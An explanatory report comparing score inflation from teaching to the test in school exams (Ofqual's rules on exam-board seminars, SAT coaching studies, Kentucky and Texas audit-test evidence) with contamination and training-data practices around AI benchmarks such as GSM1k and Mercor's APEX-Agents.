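In April 2012 the regulator Ofqual decided to end most face-to-face seminars about particular qualifications after August 2013. It made exceptions for launches of new courses and for training in how to mark pupils' coursework. Ofqual was concerned about narrow teaching as well as leaks. Paton (2012, *Ofqual*) reported that some teachers went to the seminars expecting "privileged information".

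Ofqual dropped the outright ban in 2013, before it took effect. BBC News' *Exam board seminars won't be banned, says regulator* reports that the exam system was changing quickly and teachers needed support with the new exams. The new rules instead barred anyone who had seen confidential exam material from the events. The Independent reports that Ofqual's investigation found "specific incidents of serious malpractice" but no evidence of widespread misconduct.

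The regulator later sent mystery shoppers to 56 events from 2015 onwards, and they found matters for further review at eight, according to Tes' *Ofqual raps exam boards for 'misleading' seminars*. Tes' examples are inaccurate descriptions of a qualification and misleading advice about teaching, which are errors rather than leaks. These visits are better evidence than the earlier spot checks, but they took place after the rules had changed, so they can't show how common leaks were in 2011.

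#### Examiners who wrote textbooks

Besides selling seminars, the boards endorsed textbooks, and senior examiners wrote most of them. Ofqual's *Textbooks risks and opportunities action plan* (2012) describes breaches of confidentiality as very rare, but adds that people saw a significant conflict of interest and that this was damaging confidence in exams.

Pearson had the most direct conflict because it owned Edexcel, the country's only privately owned school exam board, and published textbooks for Edexcel's courses. Ofqual's *Conclusions on Pearson Education's business separation measures* (2013) describes the regulator's concerns that a common house style might make exams more predictable for pupils who used Pearson's books, and that Pearson might promote its own books over competitors' or get them to market sooner.

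Pearson kept both its exam and textbook businesses but reorganised them. It barred textbook authors from seeing material for future exams, and gave sole responsibility for designing qualifications to a team that wasn't responsible for their commercial performance. It also split up a team that had managed and sold both products, and began giving outside publishers information about new courses on the same terms as its own publishing business.

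The evidence that these measures worked varied in quality. The accounting firm Ernst & Young found no systematic failings in the new controls, but Pearson had hired the firm, at Ofqual's request. Pearson also commissioned a survey in which 70% of teachers agreed that they researched all available publishers before buying. Just over 700 of the 10,000 people contacted replied, so the result may not represent the rest. Sales data were more informative. On average, only about a third of the schools that bought a Pearson qualification also bought a set of at least ten Pearson textbooks for it.

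Ofqual judged the remaining risk acceptable and took no further action, though it asked for another independent review in 2014. Stewart's *Ofqual orders further "conflict of interest" review into privately-owned Edexcel* quotes an assessment expert who was still "uneasy" about the ownership. Ofqual also let all the boards keep endorsing textbooks under new controls.

In 2016 Ofqual learned that a computing textbook endorsed by OCR appeared to contain a solution to two parts of that year's assessment tasks. The book had been on sale since 2012. Schools Week's *OCR fined £125k after GCSE exam answers found in textbooks* reports that Ofqual fined OCR £125,000 for failing to protect tasks whose writers had also created textbooks, and for other failures. OCR said that the errors had not affected any results.

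Breaking up companies would not necessarily prevent this kind of overlap, because the same person can write for both an exam board and a separate publisher. Pearson's rule on textbook authors targeted the problem more directly. For AI benchmarks, the equivalent would be a ban on experts writing both private test questions and training data for the same field, whichever companies pay them.

### Coaching for the SAT

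The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, long had a reason to play down the effects of preparation. Universities use the test partly because they expect it to measure readiness for study regardless of a student's school or short-term practice. If a few weeks of expensive coaching could raise scores a lot, the test would be less useful and less fair.

By 1951 the College Board was investigating whether coaching raised scores. *College Board Coaching Study. Initial Results* (French, 1952) describes an experiment at two similar private schools, in which students at Exeter were coached and students at Andover served as the comparison group. For decades afterwards the College Board maintained that coaching did little. *Can coaching truly boost SAT scores* recalls that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT for the College Board, once called the coaching schools "nothing more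 than the triumph of hope over reality".

#### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The first major challenge came from a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, begun in 1976, into whether coaching companies were making deceptive claims. By December 1978 the commission had finished its report but not published it, and testing experts feared that ETS might use its influence to keep it unpublished, according to *Release of Report on Testing Would Contradict ETS Claims* (McKibben, 1978).

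The Commission released the study in 1979. Its staff compared coached and uncoached students and found that one of two commercial schools raised SAT scores by about 25 points per section, according to the catalogue summary of the Federal Trade Commission (1981) report. Each section is scored from 200 to 800. The 1979 study argued that such gains cast doubt on the test's reliability and validity, according to The Michigan Daily's *Private coaching schools could boost test scores* (1979).

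ETS then reanalysed the data. Messick (1980), in *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, confirmed gains of 20 to 30 points per section at one coaching school and a negligible effect at the other. But students had chosen whether to attend, so Messick described the gains as a mixture of coaching and self-selection. The objection was statistically sound, although ETS had an obvious interest in making it.

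#### Why simple comparisons exaggerate

Suppose a coaching company reports how much its students improved between a preliminary test and the SAT. Some of them would have improved without the course, because they were a year older and more familiar with the test. The company needs a comparison group to estimate how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

Even then, the students who pay for coaching may differ from those who don't. Briggs (2001), in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, studied this using a national survey of American students. Coached students tended to come from wealthier families and to spend more time on homework. Their parents were more likely to encourage them to prepare, and they more often had private tutors. Even without a course, such students might improve faster than others.

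Briggs examined 4,730 students who had taken the PSAT, a preliminary test, and then either the SAT or the ACT, which are both entrance exams. Between the PSAT and the SAT, students gained about 60 points on average over both sections, whether or not they had prepared. Those who took a commercial course gained 30 points more than those who didn't. A company with such students could truthfully advertise an average gain of nearly 90 points, although about two thirds of that gain would have happened without the course.

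To remove some of the remaining bias, Briggs used regression, a method for comparing students who are alike in other measured ways:

SAT score = b₀ + b₁ × coached + b₂ × PSAT score + … + error

"Coached" is 1 for students who took a commercial course and 0 for the others. The remaining terms cover characteristics such as family background and school grades. The coefficient b₁ is the estimated effect of coaching, in points, among students who match on everything else in the equation.

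Controlling only for earlier PSAT scores, Briggs estimated the effect of coaching at 33 points for the two sections together. Adding family background and school performance reduced the estimate to 22, and adding motivation and other kinds of preparation reduced it to 21. The small change in the last step is mildly reassuring, but the survey can't have captured every difference between coached and uncoached students. Briggs's estimates also left out students who prepared but never took the test, although the survey had data on them. If some of them gave up because their preparation went badly, leaving them out would make coaching look more effective than it was.

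| Estimate | Verbal | Mathematics | Both sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, average reported by Messick | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Federal Trade Commission, more effective school | about 25 | about 25 | about 50 |
| Powers and Rock | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Briggs, earlier score only | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| Briggs, all controls | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Past advertising by preparation companies, according to Briggs | — | — | over 100 |

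*Points gained from coaching, except in the last row, which gives advertised score increases.*

The best-known of these estimates come from *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998), which appeared in a journal the following year. Powers and Rock surveyed more than 4,000 SAT takers, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programmes outside school, and used several methods to adjust for differences between coached and uncoached test takers. The estimates varied, but all were far below the companies' claims. Education Week (1998) reported average effects of 8 points on the verbal section and 18 in mathematics.

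The College Board had sponsored that survey, and both researchers worked at ETS. Briggs suggested that the public might discount findings of small effects because most researchers with access to the scores were affiliated with the companies that designed the tests. Briggs, who had no ties to the testing or coaching companies, reached a similar answer with different data. That agreement is good evidence that the test makers' interests hadn't seriously distorted the ETS researchers' estimate.

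A particular course can still be much better than the average. *Study*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardized tests, describes a professor's mathematics course whose students gained an average of 73 points in its second year, against 13 for a comparison group. This was a small study of the professor's own teaching, so it is weak evidence about coaching in general. According to FairTest's *Redux*, the professor also faulted the coaching companies for making no serious effort to substantiate their claims publicly.

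#### The College Board's own preparation

The College Board sold its own preparation materials while disputing that coaching could raise scores substantially. These positions weren't strictly contradictory, because a student might reasonably pay for a book of practice questions to gain 20 points. But one part of the organisation benefited from demand for preparation, while the reputation of its main product depended on preparation not mattering much.

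In 2015 the College Board began to offer free SAT practice with Khan Academy, a nonprofit that runs online courses. Free practice reduced the advantage of families who could afford a tutor. It also gave the College Board a new reason to announce large gains, which would reflect well on its own programme. *Can coaching truly boost SAT scores* reports that the organisation had denied for years that coaching could work and now said that it could, while a page on its website still put the typical gain at 8 points for verbal and 18 for mathematics.

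The effect of coaching on scores may not have changed. Students who complete many hours of free practice are also self-selected and probably more motivated than those who give up, so their gains call for the same caution as gains reported by a coaching company. Similarly, a data vendor that reports how much a customer's model improved on the vendor's benchmark needs to show what the model would have scored with the customer's other training but without the purchased data.

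### How far the comparison with AI goes

In most of the school cases the overlap between test and preparation had an ordinary cause, such as an examiner with a second job or two editors who liked the same passage. The WJEC seminar is the clearest exception. Ofqual acted largely to reduce the risk of harm and protect public confidence. Those are legitimate reasons for rules, because a grade is useful only if people trust it, but they don't show how many pupils the conflicts affected, or by how much.

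The small effects of coaching on SAT scores offer only limited reassurance about AI benchmarks. A typical student has perhaps a few dozen hours to prepare, and the benefits diminish quickly. *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT*, an ETS study, found that each equal increase in scores was associated with multiplying the hours spent. Average gains much above 20 to 30 points per section would have required nearly full-time schooling.

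An AI developer can provide that much practice by training a model on thousands of tasks in a benchmark's format and repeating them as often as it likes, so preparation could raise a model's score much more than a student's. But a large gain would not prove that the score was inflated. The longer SAT programmes in the ETS study probably spent more of their time teaching knowledge and skills and less on practice questions, and a model that trains on thousands of realistic legal tasks may also learn some law.

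## How can a real gain be told from teaching to the test?

A higher score is good evidence of learning only if the questions still represent the whole subject. The usual check is a second test of the same ability, called an audit test, that nobody has prepared for. In American schools, gains on audit tests have often been much smaller than gains on the tests teachers prepared pupils for, and in one well-known case the audit test showed no gain.

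### A test is a sample

No exam can cover everything in eighth-grade mathematics. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) describes how test makers narrow the subject in stages. They choose which parts to include, list the skills to test, decide how many questions of each type to use, and keep the questions that work well in trials.

The result is only a sample of the subject. As Mehrens argued, it stops representing the whole if teachers concentrate on the sampled parts.

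The testing specialist Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, gives each skill two weights. One is how much the skill affects the test score (w), and the other is how much it matters for the conclusion people want to draw (v). If preparation changes performance on each skill by Δp, then:

- change in the score = Σ w × Δp
- change in the ability = Σ v × Δp
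- score inflation = Σ (w − v) × Δp

Suppose a subject has four equally important topics and the test covers three of them equally. Teachers move lesson time from the fourth topic to the tested ones, and pupils improve by 10 percentage points on each tested topic but get 6 points worse on the fourth. The score rises by 10 points, but performance across the subject rises by only (10 + 10 + 10 − 6) / 4 = 6 points. The other 4 points are inflation, even though the pupils learned everything they answered correctly.

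### Four ways to raise a score

Students can score higher by learning more of the subject when their teachers spend more time on it, work harder or find better methods. These gains should also appear on other tests and outside school.

The second is narrowing, which Koretz calls reallocation. Teachers spend more time on tested material and less on the rest, as in the example above. This isn't always bad, since the neglected material may be unimportant, but it inflates scores when people still care about that material.

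The third is coaching, in which pupils learn the test's format, scoring rules or other details that have little to do with the subject. Koretz describes a New York standard on comparing numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. Four of the five questions that tested it over four years asked pupils to choose the largest of four numbers. A pupil could learn to pick the number with the biggest exponent, and to break ties by the biggest number in front, without knowing what an exponent is. The equivalent for an AI model is learning what a benchmark's rubrics tend to reward.

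The fourth is cheating, such as obtaining the questions in advance or changing answers afterwards.

Narrowing and coaching both depend on a test being predictable. In work that Koretz summarises, Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz found that New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests covered only 58% of the state's standards over three years. Test makers have ordinary reasons to keep tests predictable. Adapting an old question is cheaper than inventing a new one, similar questions make it easier to compare one year with the next, and teachers and parents complain when a test surprises them.

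Koretz argued in Education Week in 2008 that even a test that is "right on target" will produce inflated scores if teachers neglect other important material. Some of the worst cases of inflation came from Kentucky, whose test followed the state's standards closely.

### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1976 paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This principle is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was achievement tests, which he said can be useful indicators under normal teaching but lose their value when the scores become the goal.

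E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardized tests, had made a similar point in 1951, when few American schools faced serious consequences for their scores. In a passage that Koretz quotes, he warned that continued use of a test tends to weaken the correlation between its scores and the real aims of teaching.

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a standard handbook, endorses the view that evidence of validity from low-stakes testing is inadequate once a test is used to hold people accountable. Similarly, a benchmark maker may show at launch that scores agree well with experts' opinions of the models, but that finding may not hold after developers have spent a year training for the benchmark.

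### How an audit test measures inflation

Two tests rarely share a scale, so researchers first convert gains into standard deviations:

- gain = (later average − earlier average) / standard deviation
- score inflation = gain on the prepared-for test − gain on the audit test
- transfer ratio = gain on the audit test / gain on the prepared-for test

In the example with four topics, suppose the audit test covers all four equally and pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on both tests. The gain is 10 / 20 = 0.5 standard deviations on the test they prepared for and 6 / 20 = 0.3 on the audit test. Inflation is therefore 0.2 standard deviations, and the transfer ratio is 0.6, meaning 60% of the gain carried over.

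For a sense of scale, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, cite a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations in third-grade reading between small and large classes in Tennessee. They avoid comparing pass rates because one test may be harder to pass than another, and because a pass rate doesn't change when pupils already well above the passing mark improve.

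The transfer ratio is unreliable when the gain on the prepared-for test is small, because a little noise in either test can then change the ratio a lot. Inflation doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was real. It's best to report both.

### What the school studies found

#### Every state above average

In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that many states and schools described their pupils as above average, according to an article published by the teachers' union AFT. He found that every state using nationally normed tests made this claim. People called it the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

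Every state can score above the "national average" on such a test, although Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dan Koretz's Big Con* calls this result "a statistical impossibility". The average comes from a sample of pupils whom the publisher tested in some earlier year, and pupils everywhere may since have improved or just got used to the test. Robert Linn, who studied the effect, listed old norms among its causes, along with repeated use of the same test form and the exclusion of some pupils from testing.

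Cannell's finding showed that the public was getting a misleading picture, but it couldn't show how much of the problem came from teaching to the test.

#### A district that changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) ran a more direct check in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district gave its third-graders one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986, then switched to another, "Test B". Teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores.

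Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched from Test C to Test B, partly because Test B had newer and harder norms, but they had recovered by 1990. The researchers then gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The typical school scored about four academic months lower on it than in 1986. If the recovery on Test B had reflected a real gain in mathematics, scores on Test C should have held up.

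About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but the 51st on Test C. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations.

The results in reading were less consistent. The same comparison put the median pupil at the 42nd percentile on Test B and the 38th on Test C, but the difference disappeared when the researchers expressed the scores as grade levels. On an alternative test they wrote, with open-ended questions and other unfamiliar formats, pupils scored 7 percentile points lower in reading and 15 lower in mathematics. The researchers used two other districts to adjust for the greater difficulty of these formats.

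They also gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with the same format but different questions, mainly to check whether pupils would try less hard on a test that didn't count.

| Subject | District's Test B | Parallel form of Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 57 | 55 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 78 |
| Vocabulary | 61 | 63 |

*Median national percentile ranks. About 135 pupils took each pair of tests.*

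Scores on Test B and its parallel form were almost the same, so poor motivation can't easily explain the large gaps on the other tests. The result also helps to answer a later objection from Nonpartisan Education Review's *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which questions whether high stakes alone cause inflation and names lax test security and cheating among the other possible factors. If pupils had seen the questions on Test B, or teachers had corrected their answers, scores should have dropped on the parallel form. Pupils took the parallel form a few weeks later, so practice could have hidden a small drop, but probably not one of 15 percentile points.

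The parallel form also failed to detect the inflation. Pupils did just as well on new questions of the familiar kind, and the inflation appeared only when the researchers used a different test.

Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) quotes Koretz as saying that the only possible explanation was teaching tailored to the district's test. That claim was probably too strong for a preliminary study of one grade in one district. But the researchers ruled out a change in pupils' backgrounds as the main cause, because minority enrolment in the schools had hardly changed on average.

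Such studies are hard to arrange. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences if anyone identified it.

#### Kentucky

In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and punish schools according to their results on a new state test, KIRIS. The state legislature required the test to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to a sample of pupils across the country. Schools face no consequences for their NAEP scores, so they have little reason to prepare for it. This made NAEP an unusually good audit test for Kentucky.

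Koretz reports that over two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but did not rise at all on NAEP. In mathematics, Koretz and Barron (1998) found that fourth- and eighth-grade gains were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. According to the National Research Council, Kentucky's NAEP gains in mathematics were typical of other states. High-school pupils also made large gains on KIRIS that did not appear in their scores on the ACT university entrance exam, although that test measures somewhat different abilities.

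KIRIS relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so score inflation isn't limited to multiple-choice tests. Many professional AI benchmarks also grade open-ended work against a rubric.

Kentucky's own teachers were sceptical about the early gains. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed them about the causes in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. According to the National Research Council, more than half said that familiarity with the test and work with practice materials had each contributed a great deal to their school's gains, but only 16% said this of broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

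#### Texas

Texas pupils had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to finish high school, and the scores affected how the state judged teachers and principals. The state released the questions after each exam and wrote new ones for the next, but the new questions looked very similar to the old ones. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein and colleagues compared the TAAS with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the TAAS, the gains ranged from 0.31 for white pupils to 0.49.

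| State, grade and subject | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Inflation | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | about 0.75 | about 0 | about 0.75 | about 0 |
| Kentucky, grades 4 and 8 mathematics | about four times the NAEP gain | — | — | about 0.25 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, white pupils | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, pupils of colour | up to 0.49 | 0.15 | up to 0.34 | at least 0.31 |

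*Gains and inflation in standard deviations. Inflation and transfer ratios are calculated from the published gains.*

The two tests also differed on the gap between black and white pupils in Texas. On NAEP, the gap was large and growing slightly, while on the TAAS it was smaller and shrinking quickly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have done more test preparation. Score inflation can therefore distort comparisons between groups as well as the overall trend. An AI leaderboard has the same weakness if some developers train their models for it much more than others do.

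In a separate study, the researchers gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the TAAS in mathematics tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between the schools' average scores was only 0.02. The schools' averages on the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 or more.

With only 20 schools, chance could move a correlation near zero by about 0.4 in either direction, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise. But the pattern could arise if schools prepared their students differently, because this would hide real differences between schools but not between classmates. For AI, this suggests comparing how two benchmarks rank different developers. Comparing two versions of one developer's model could miss inflated scores, because both versions may have had the same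 preparation and so keep the same order on both benchmarks.

### Other explanations for a gap

A gap between two tests can arise without inflation if the tests measure different things. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that nobody should be surprised when scores rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a more general one. This is a fair criticism of the Texas comparison, but it's less convincing for Kentucky, which had built its test around NAEP's framework.

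Whether a gain is real also depends on what people want to learn from the score. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington, D.C., who hires people from Virginia, Maryland and the capital. These places had different curricula, but the employer expects all the applicants to be able to use the same mathematics. To that employer, a gain limited to Virginia's curriculum would be partly inflated. Similarly, a law firm choosing an AI model wants to know about legal work in general and has no special interest in one vendor's specification.

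Results can differ even between tests that nobody prepares for. Koretz notes that the scores of Iowa's pupils fell nearly twice as fast on one low-stakes test in the 1970s as the same pupils' scores did on another a year later. A small gap on a single audit test is weak evidence, so it is better to use several.

Ceilings can distort the comparison in either direction. If many pupils already get nearly everything right on the test they prepared for, their scores have little room to rise, and inflation will look smaller than it is. Klein and colleagues found signs of this in the 20 schools they studied, where 9% of pupils answered at least 95% of the TAAS mathematics questions correctly. A ceiling on the audit test makes a real gain look inflated. This second case is common in AI, where older benchmarks that might serve as audit tests are often nearly solved.

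Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues point out that this shouldn't affect gains if effort stays equally low from year to year. With AI models, the people running the test choose how long a model may reason, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. If a developer uses generous settings on the famous benchmark and the auditor uses more restrictive ones, part of the gap will come from the settings.

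The set of test takers can change too. Kentucky's NAEP reading score rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, with a standard error of 2.1. Over the same period, the share of pupils excluded from the test, such as those with disabilities, rose from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to an analysis published by NCES, the federal education statistics centre. The later average may therefore have left out weaker pupils. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher checked this using the excluded pupils' results on the state's own test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. So Kentucky's pupils did improve on the audit test, some years after their state scores first jumped.

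Later nationwide comparisons were less dramatic. A 2008 Center on Education Policy study, cited by the National Research Council, found that state and NAEP scores generally rose together between 2003 and 2007, though NAEP gains tended to be smaller. Koretz describes such disparities as common but not universal.

### Fresh questions for AI models

AI researchers have mostly used a simpler check, which is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones.

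In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data vendor Scale AI created GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, the popular set of school mathematics problems. They hired people to write about 1,200 new problems without help from AI and matched the new set to the old one in difficulty. In the final version of the paper, the worst-affected model scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. An earlier draft put the largest drop at 13 points.

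Several models in Microsoft's Phi family and from the French company Mistral scored consistently lower on new problems than on GSM8K. The leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some of them had memorised questions. But even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

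If a model solves 80% of each set, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 1.6 percentage points, so the comparison can't reliably distinguish a gap of less than about 3 points from chance. Scale also sold private evaluations, so it had an interest in showing that public benchmarks were unreliable, but it reported that the most prominent models did well.

Yearly competitions are another source of new questions. MathArena, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues described in 2025, tests models on mathematics contests soon after the organisers release the problems. Its researchers found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American contest for school students. But the best models also did well on newer and harder contests, so contamination explained only part of their success.

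A maker can also compare models' scores on public and private tasks. Scale's SWE-Bench Pro, released in 2025, has public programming tasks from open-source projects and private tasks from the code of start-up companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 18% of the private ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23% and 15%. This is weaker evidence of inflation than the GSM1k results because the two sets come from different kinds of software, and the companies' code may have been harder to work with. To separate the two explanations, Scale would need to test models that couldn't have seen the public code and check whether their scores fell by as much.

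Wohnig and colleagues propose that a benchmark replace a fixed fraction of its questions in every round, with the option of releasing the old ones for research. Outsiders could then compare each model's scores on old and new questions without waiting for a special study. The maker would have to keep the difficulty constant, or adjust for changes in it, so that lower scores on a harder batch weren't mistaken for evidence of contamination.

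#### What fresh questions miss

New questions of the same type are good at exposing memorisation but poor at exposing coaching and narrowing. A model trained on thousands of tasks written to a benchmark's specification has, in effect, prepared for the new questions too. The parallel form of Test B showed nothing wrong in the 1991 study for the same reason.

| How the score rose | New questions, same format and topics | Different format, same topics | Same format, untested topics |
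|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the whole subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrowing to tested topics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coaching on format or rubric | Yes | No | Partly |
| Seeing the questions | No | No | No |

*Whether the gain would carry over to each kind of second test. Real cases are usually mixtures.*

A new private test set from the same maker therefore can't replace an audit test. The auditor needs a different group of experts, with their own rubrics and view of what the work involves. The auditor should also test models that didn't train on the vendor's data, to check whether the two benchmarks simply measure different things.

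To measure gains in standard deviations without a population of pupils, an auditor can give both benchmarks to the same group of models and use the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose a model gains 24 percentage points on a vendor's benchmark, where the group's standard deviation is 12, and 8 points on an audit benchmark, where it is 10. The gains are 2.0 and 0.8 standard deviations, so the transfer ratio is 0.4. The ratio depends on which models are in the group, so the auditor should choose them in advance and publish the list.

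Estimates of inflation are imprecise when benchmarks are small. Each estimate combines four scores, from two tests taken before and after training. With 200 tasks per test and about half of them solved, the standard error is about 7 percentage points if the four scores are independent, although it is smaller if performance on the same tasks is correlated before and after training. Koretz warned in 1991 that long, realistic tasks can be less precise than short questions. A test has fewer of them to average over, and success on one poorly predicts success on another. An audit of a benchmark of day-long professional tasks would therefore detect only large inflation unless it used many of these expensive tasks.

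## What happens when a benchmark's maker sells training data that resembles it?

In 2026 Mercor and its partners trained several open AI models on tasks that Mercor sells, then tested them on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of professional work. The models' scores rose a lot. One model also improved on two tests by other makers, but only by about a third as much as on the law tasks in APEX-Agents. The training seems to have taught some skills that are useful elsewhere and some that mainly help on APEX-Agents.

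### The test and the practice tasks

The APEX-Agents benchmark has 480 tasks, split equally between corporate law, management consulting and investment banking. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a project, such as planning a wellness company's expansion, with one person playing the customer. Their emails, spreadsheets and slides became a "world" of about 166 files. The professionals then wrote tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files. One short task is to find a company's price-to-earnings ratio when the share price is in one file and the earnings are in another.

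There are 33 worlds. Each task has a rubric of about four criteria. An AI model marks each criterion as met or not met, and an agent passes the task only if it meets all of them.

Mercor also sells tasks of this kind for training. Its catalogue, *Off-the-shelf data*, lists 2,620 of them as "APEX Agents", including 830 in finance, 590 in consulting and 530 in law. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes the tasks the company used for training as having the "same shape" as the benchmark, though they contain none of the benchmark's worlds or prompts. These tasks are the closest equivalent in AI to the practice books that school publishers sold for a particular test.

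The catalogue also includes datasets named after other organisations' benchmarks, such as GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Mercor sells 10,000 training tasks for Terminal-Bench and runs a leaderboard on its own extended version. Mercor reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 83.5% on the original and 47.5% on the extended version. Mercor's tasks may be harder, so the gap doesn't show that the original score is inflated.

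Taking training and test tasks from the same source is normal in machine learning. But good results on new tasks of a familiar kind can't rule out coaching, as with the parallel form of Test B. Surge AI acknowledges this problem with training environments, where new tasks share the tools, graders and templates that a model may have learned to exploit.

#### Is the benchmark public?

Mercor contradicts itself about whether outsiders can see the whole test. On its leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, it says that the entire dataset is open-source, but further down that "the full task set stays private".

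The first statement is correct. Mercor's download page, *APEX–Agents*, offers all 480 tasks with expert answers, and *APEX-Agents*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, also describes the benchmark as open-source. The other statement may be left over from an earlier plan. *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark*, an unfinished announcement by Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025), describes a test of 315 tasks, of which Mercor would release only 90.

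Mercor forbids developers to train on the public tasks but relies largely on them to comply. The company calls the benchmark "held-out", meaning that its own training runs excluded those tasks.

### Three training runs

The first run was in January 2026. Applied Compute, a company that trains AI agents for businesses, used 874 practice tasks to train GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report in *Expert data drives model performance* that the model's Pass@1 nearly doubled from 3.8%, and tripled in corporate law. The absolute gain was small. A score of 3.8% is about 18 of 480 tasks, so the trained model solved at most 18 more.

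In February Applied Compute trained the newer GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, report that the model rose from 17th to 4th place by mean score (the average share of criteria a model meets). It came first in corporate law, where its Pass@1 rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in a talk published by Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, that the computing for the training cost about $500,000.

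In September Mercor published results from its own training run, which used 1,928 tasks and open training software from Berkeley. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, improved from 16.11% to 27.29% on 480 test tasks. Even if Mercor tested each version only once, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gain.

Mercor (2026) also reported that a June run with another company, Trajectory Labs, raised OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 5% to 25%.

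#### The effect of the test software

Some improvements came from changes to the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and runs it through a task. Mercor's harness had several faults. For example, its PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and its PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing these faults and making other changes, such as adding a reminder to finish before running out of space, raised the mean score of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor estimates that one full pass through the training tasks with the old harness would have raised the score about as much.

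APEX-Agents therefore partly measures how well a model handles Mercor's software. Mercor warns that a model trained in a faulty harness will learn to work around the faults. Such a model would have an advantage over a competitor that first encountered those faults in the test.

The February comparison has a related weakness, because GLM-4.7 ran in one harness before training and a simpler one afterwards. Foody and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say the original harness often improves performance. If so, the comparison understates the gain from training. But Vidgen and colleagues explain that agents in the original harness start with almost no tools and have to add each one before using it. GLM-4.7 ran code in 19% of its attempts before training and 98% afterwards, and the change of harness may account for some of that difference.

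A smaller problem with the September run is that Mercor used the 480 benchmark tasks to compare training settings on the smaller model before choosing settings for the large one. Picking the best of a few noisy results slightly inflates the winner's score, but this probably accounts for no more than about one point of the 11-point gain.

A more important gap is that Mercor had no comparison group. Mercor concludes that data mattered more than the training method, because the best single change to the method added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But any training with tools and rewards might have helped. To isolate the value of its own tasks, Mercor would need to train a second copy of the same model on somebody else's tasks for the same length of time.

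### Did the models learn the work or the exam?

*Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026), by a Mercor researcher, examines whether the February model's gains carried over to three other benchmarks. The model's score rose from 55.0% to 62.7% on OpenAI's GDPval, and from 26.5% to 34.6% on Toolathlon, which tests whether agents can work across many software tools. Its score rose from 52.5% to 58.2% on APEX, Mercor's older benchmark, which gives models the files they need and requires no tools.

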